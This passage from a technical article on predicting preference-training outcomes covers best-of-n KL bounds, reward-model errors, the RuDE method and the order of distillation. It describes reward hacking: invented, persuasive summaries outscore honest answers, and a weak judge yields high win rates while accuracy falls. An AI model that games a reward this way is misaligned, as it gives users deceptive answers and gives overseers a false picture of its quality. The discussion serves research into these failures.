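or about 3.2 nats at n = 64. To derive it, describe each response by u, the share of the base model's responses that score lower. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n its density is n·u^(n − 1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·log u, and the average of log u for the best of n is −1/n.

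The derivation requires a very large number of possible responses, each of them unlikely, and no ties. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If the base model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

In the missing-paper example, the best of 64 responses is honest 12% of the time under both a pass-or-fail judge with random tie-breaking and a graded reward that ranks every honest answer first. The divergence is only about 0.4 nats with the pass-or-fail judge, but close to 3.2 nats with the graded reward. The additional 2.8 nats come from selecting for other qualities among responses of the same kind.

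For comparing base models, a curve of the reward itself, measured with the same reward model and prompts, is more useful than a curve of win rates. The best of n responses beats a single fresh response from the same base model with probability at most n/(n + 1), because the highest-scoring of n + 1 responses is equally likely to be any of them. At n = 64 this limit is 98.5%. When ties are rare, every base model, including one that never gives an honest answer, comes close to this limit if the same reward model is used to select the best response and to judge the comparison.

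### How an imperfect reward model inflates the curve

Choosing the response with the highest score also favors responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 64 responses then has an average score of about 3.3 but an average true quality of only about 1.7, so the reward curve shows twice the true gain. Drawing more samples doesn't change this ratio.

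Errors concentrated in a few responses do more damage. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses to the missing-paper request are invented summaries so persuasive that they outscore every honest answer, and honest answers outscore everything else. The best of N responses is honest exactly when the sample contains an honest answer and no persuasive invention. The probability of this rises from 0.2% at N = 1 to a peak of 6.7% near N = 91, then falls to 3.1% at N = 256 and 0.004% at N = 1,000, even though the average reward rises throughout.

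Training can produce a similar pattern. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, models trained by online DPO against a weak judge often reached win rates above 0.9 while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10%, and some outputs collapsed outright. A second judge that took no part in the selection would help expose such gains, provided it doesn't share the first judge's errors.

A reward model that works well for selection may still be poor for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted their performance in best-of-N. In RLHF, performance also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family.

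Accuracy on recorded preferences is an even weaker guide. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasons, and found a correlation of only 0.37 between their accuracy on one dataset and the results of RLHF. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. A score that also measured whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95. These studies compare reward models, so they show how the reward model can make a prediction fail, but not how well a base model's curve predicts the results of training.

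### Predicting from how well a base model judges responses

Base models follow instructions poorly, so *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can tell a better response from a worse one. Its method, RuDE, builds on four benchmarks that grade answers by written rubrics. The benchmarks cover medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing.

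For each request, Gemini 3 Pro writes a response, and GPT-4.1 checks it against every rubric and sends it back for revision until it meets them all. Gemini then writes a second response of similar length that violates one to five chosen rubrics and satisfies the rest, and GPT-4.1 checks this one too. This process produced 28,683 pairs. People agreed with the labels on 92% of a sample of 100.

The base model sees two worked examples and then a pair of responses, labeled A and B in random order. Its score is the share of pairs on which it favors the better response. The task is harder when the worse response breaks fewer rubrics. On complex instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 93.1% when the worse response broke five rubrics and 70.1% when it broke one.

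Li and colleagues compared these scores with how well each model's released instruction-tuned version performed on the original benchmarks. The correlation was 0.91 for complex instructions and above 0.90 for the others. Scores on standard knowledge tests correlated only weakly with results on the medical benchmark.

The comparison covers models from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, made by several companies that each used their own post-training. Larger and newer models tend to do better at both tasks, so a high correlation doesn't show that RuDE could choose among versions of one model, which pass@64 did in Kang and colleagues' study. The RuDE score may also partly measure whether a base model can handle the format, since Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

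A small reinforcement learning experiment controls the training better. Li and colleagues trained three base models for 200 steps on the medical benchmark, with rewards based on its rubrics. The final order matched the RuDE scores on that benchmark: Qwen2.5-14B (63.6%) came first, Qwen3-4B (53.9%) second and Qwen2.5-7B (40.7%) last. Size alone wouldn't have predicted that Qwen3-4B would beat the larger Qwen2.5-7B. But three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and rubric rewards are more like a checker that gives partial credit than like people's free choices.

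RuDE also measures how well a base model chooses between responses, which is different from p(x). A base model might pick the honest answer about the missing paper every time it sees both options, yet write an honest answer in only 0.2% of its own responses. It would then score well even though online training would almost never sample the behavior.

### Preference training from models with different coverage

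Cha and Cho (2025) come closer to testing coverage directly in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. Distilling a model into a smaller one tends to drop rare behaviors, so they asked whether preference training should come before or after distillation.

Cha and Cho's first experiment replaced text with points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, and the reward was highest at the center of one of them. One starting model had six components, and the other, which was distilled from it, had three or four. The six-component model produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-component one. They trained both kinds of model with PPO, GRPO and DPO, then distilled the trained six-component model to the smaller size. Over 20 runs per setting, training before distillation gave higher rewards in nearly all settings, with less variation between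 runs. Longer PPO training did not close the gap in reward.

In a second experiment, Cha and Cho trained a language model with 360 million parameters on text from a larger model, then distilled it into one with 135 million. Preference training on the 360-million-parameter model, followed by distillation, again gave a higher reward than preference training on the smaller one, with both PPO and online DPO. The starting models differed in size as well as coverage, and there were only three runs per method. The reward was the likelihood of the text under another small model, which they had trained to favor common text, so the experiment did not test a rare behavior like honesty about a missing paper.

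Their theoretical argument is stronger than the arithmetic supports. They say the penalty for leaving the reference model overwhelms any reward as a behavior's starting probability approaches zero, but the penalty grows only logarithmically as that probability falls. At β = 0.1, making a behavior with p = 0.002 certain incurs a penalty of 0.62, less than a reward of 1. Starting from one in a million, the penalty is 1.38. They also argue that DPO's gradient vanishes on pairs whose preferred response is nearly absent from the reference model. However, every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, and the weight shrinks only as the margin grows. For a behavior as rare as the one in the example, failing to sample it is more likely to hinder online training than the penalty is.

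To adapt Kang and colleagues' study to preference training, researchers would start with a dozen or more versions of one model, all the same size. They would measure p(x) and the best-reward-of-N curve for each version, give them all the same preference training, and have people judge the results. Neither Cha and Cho nor Li and colleagues ran such a comparison, so it remains unconfirmed whether these measurements can predict the results of preference training as accurately as pass@64 predicted those of RLVR on mathematics.
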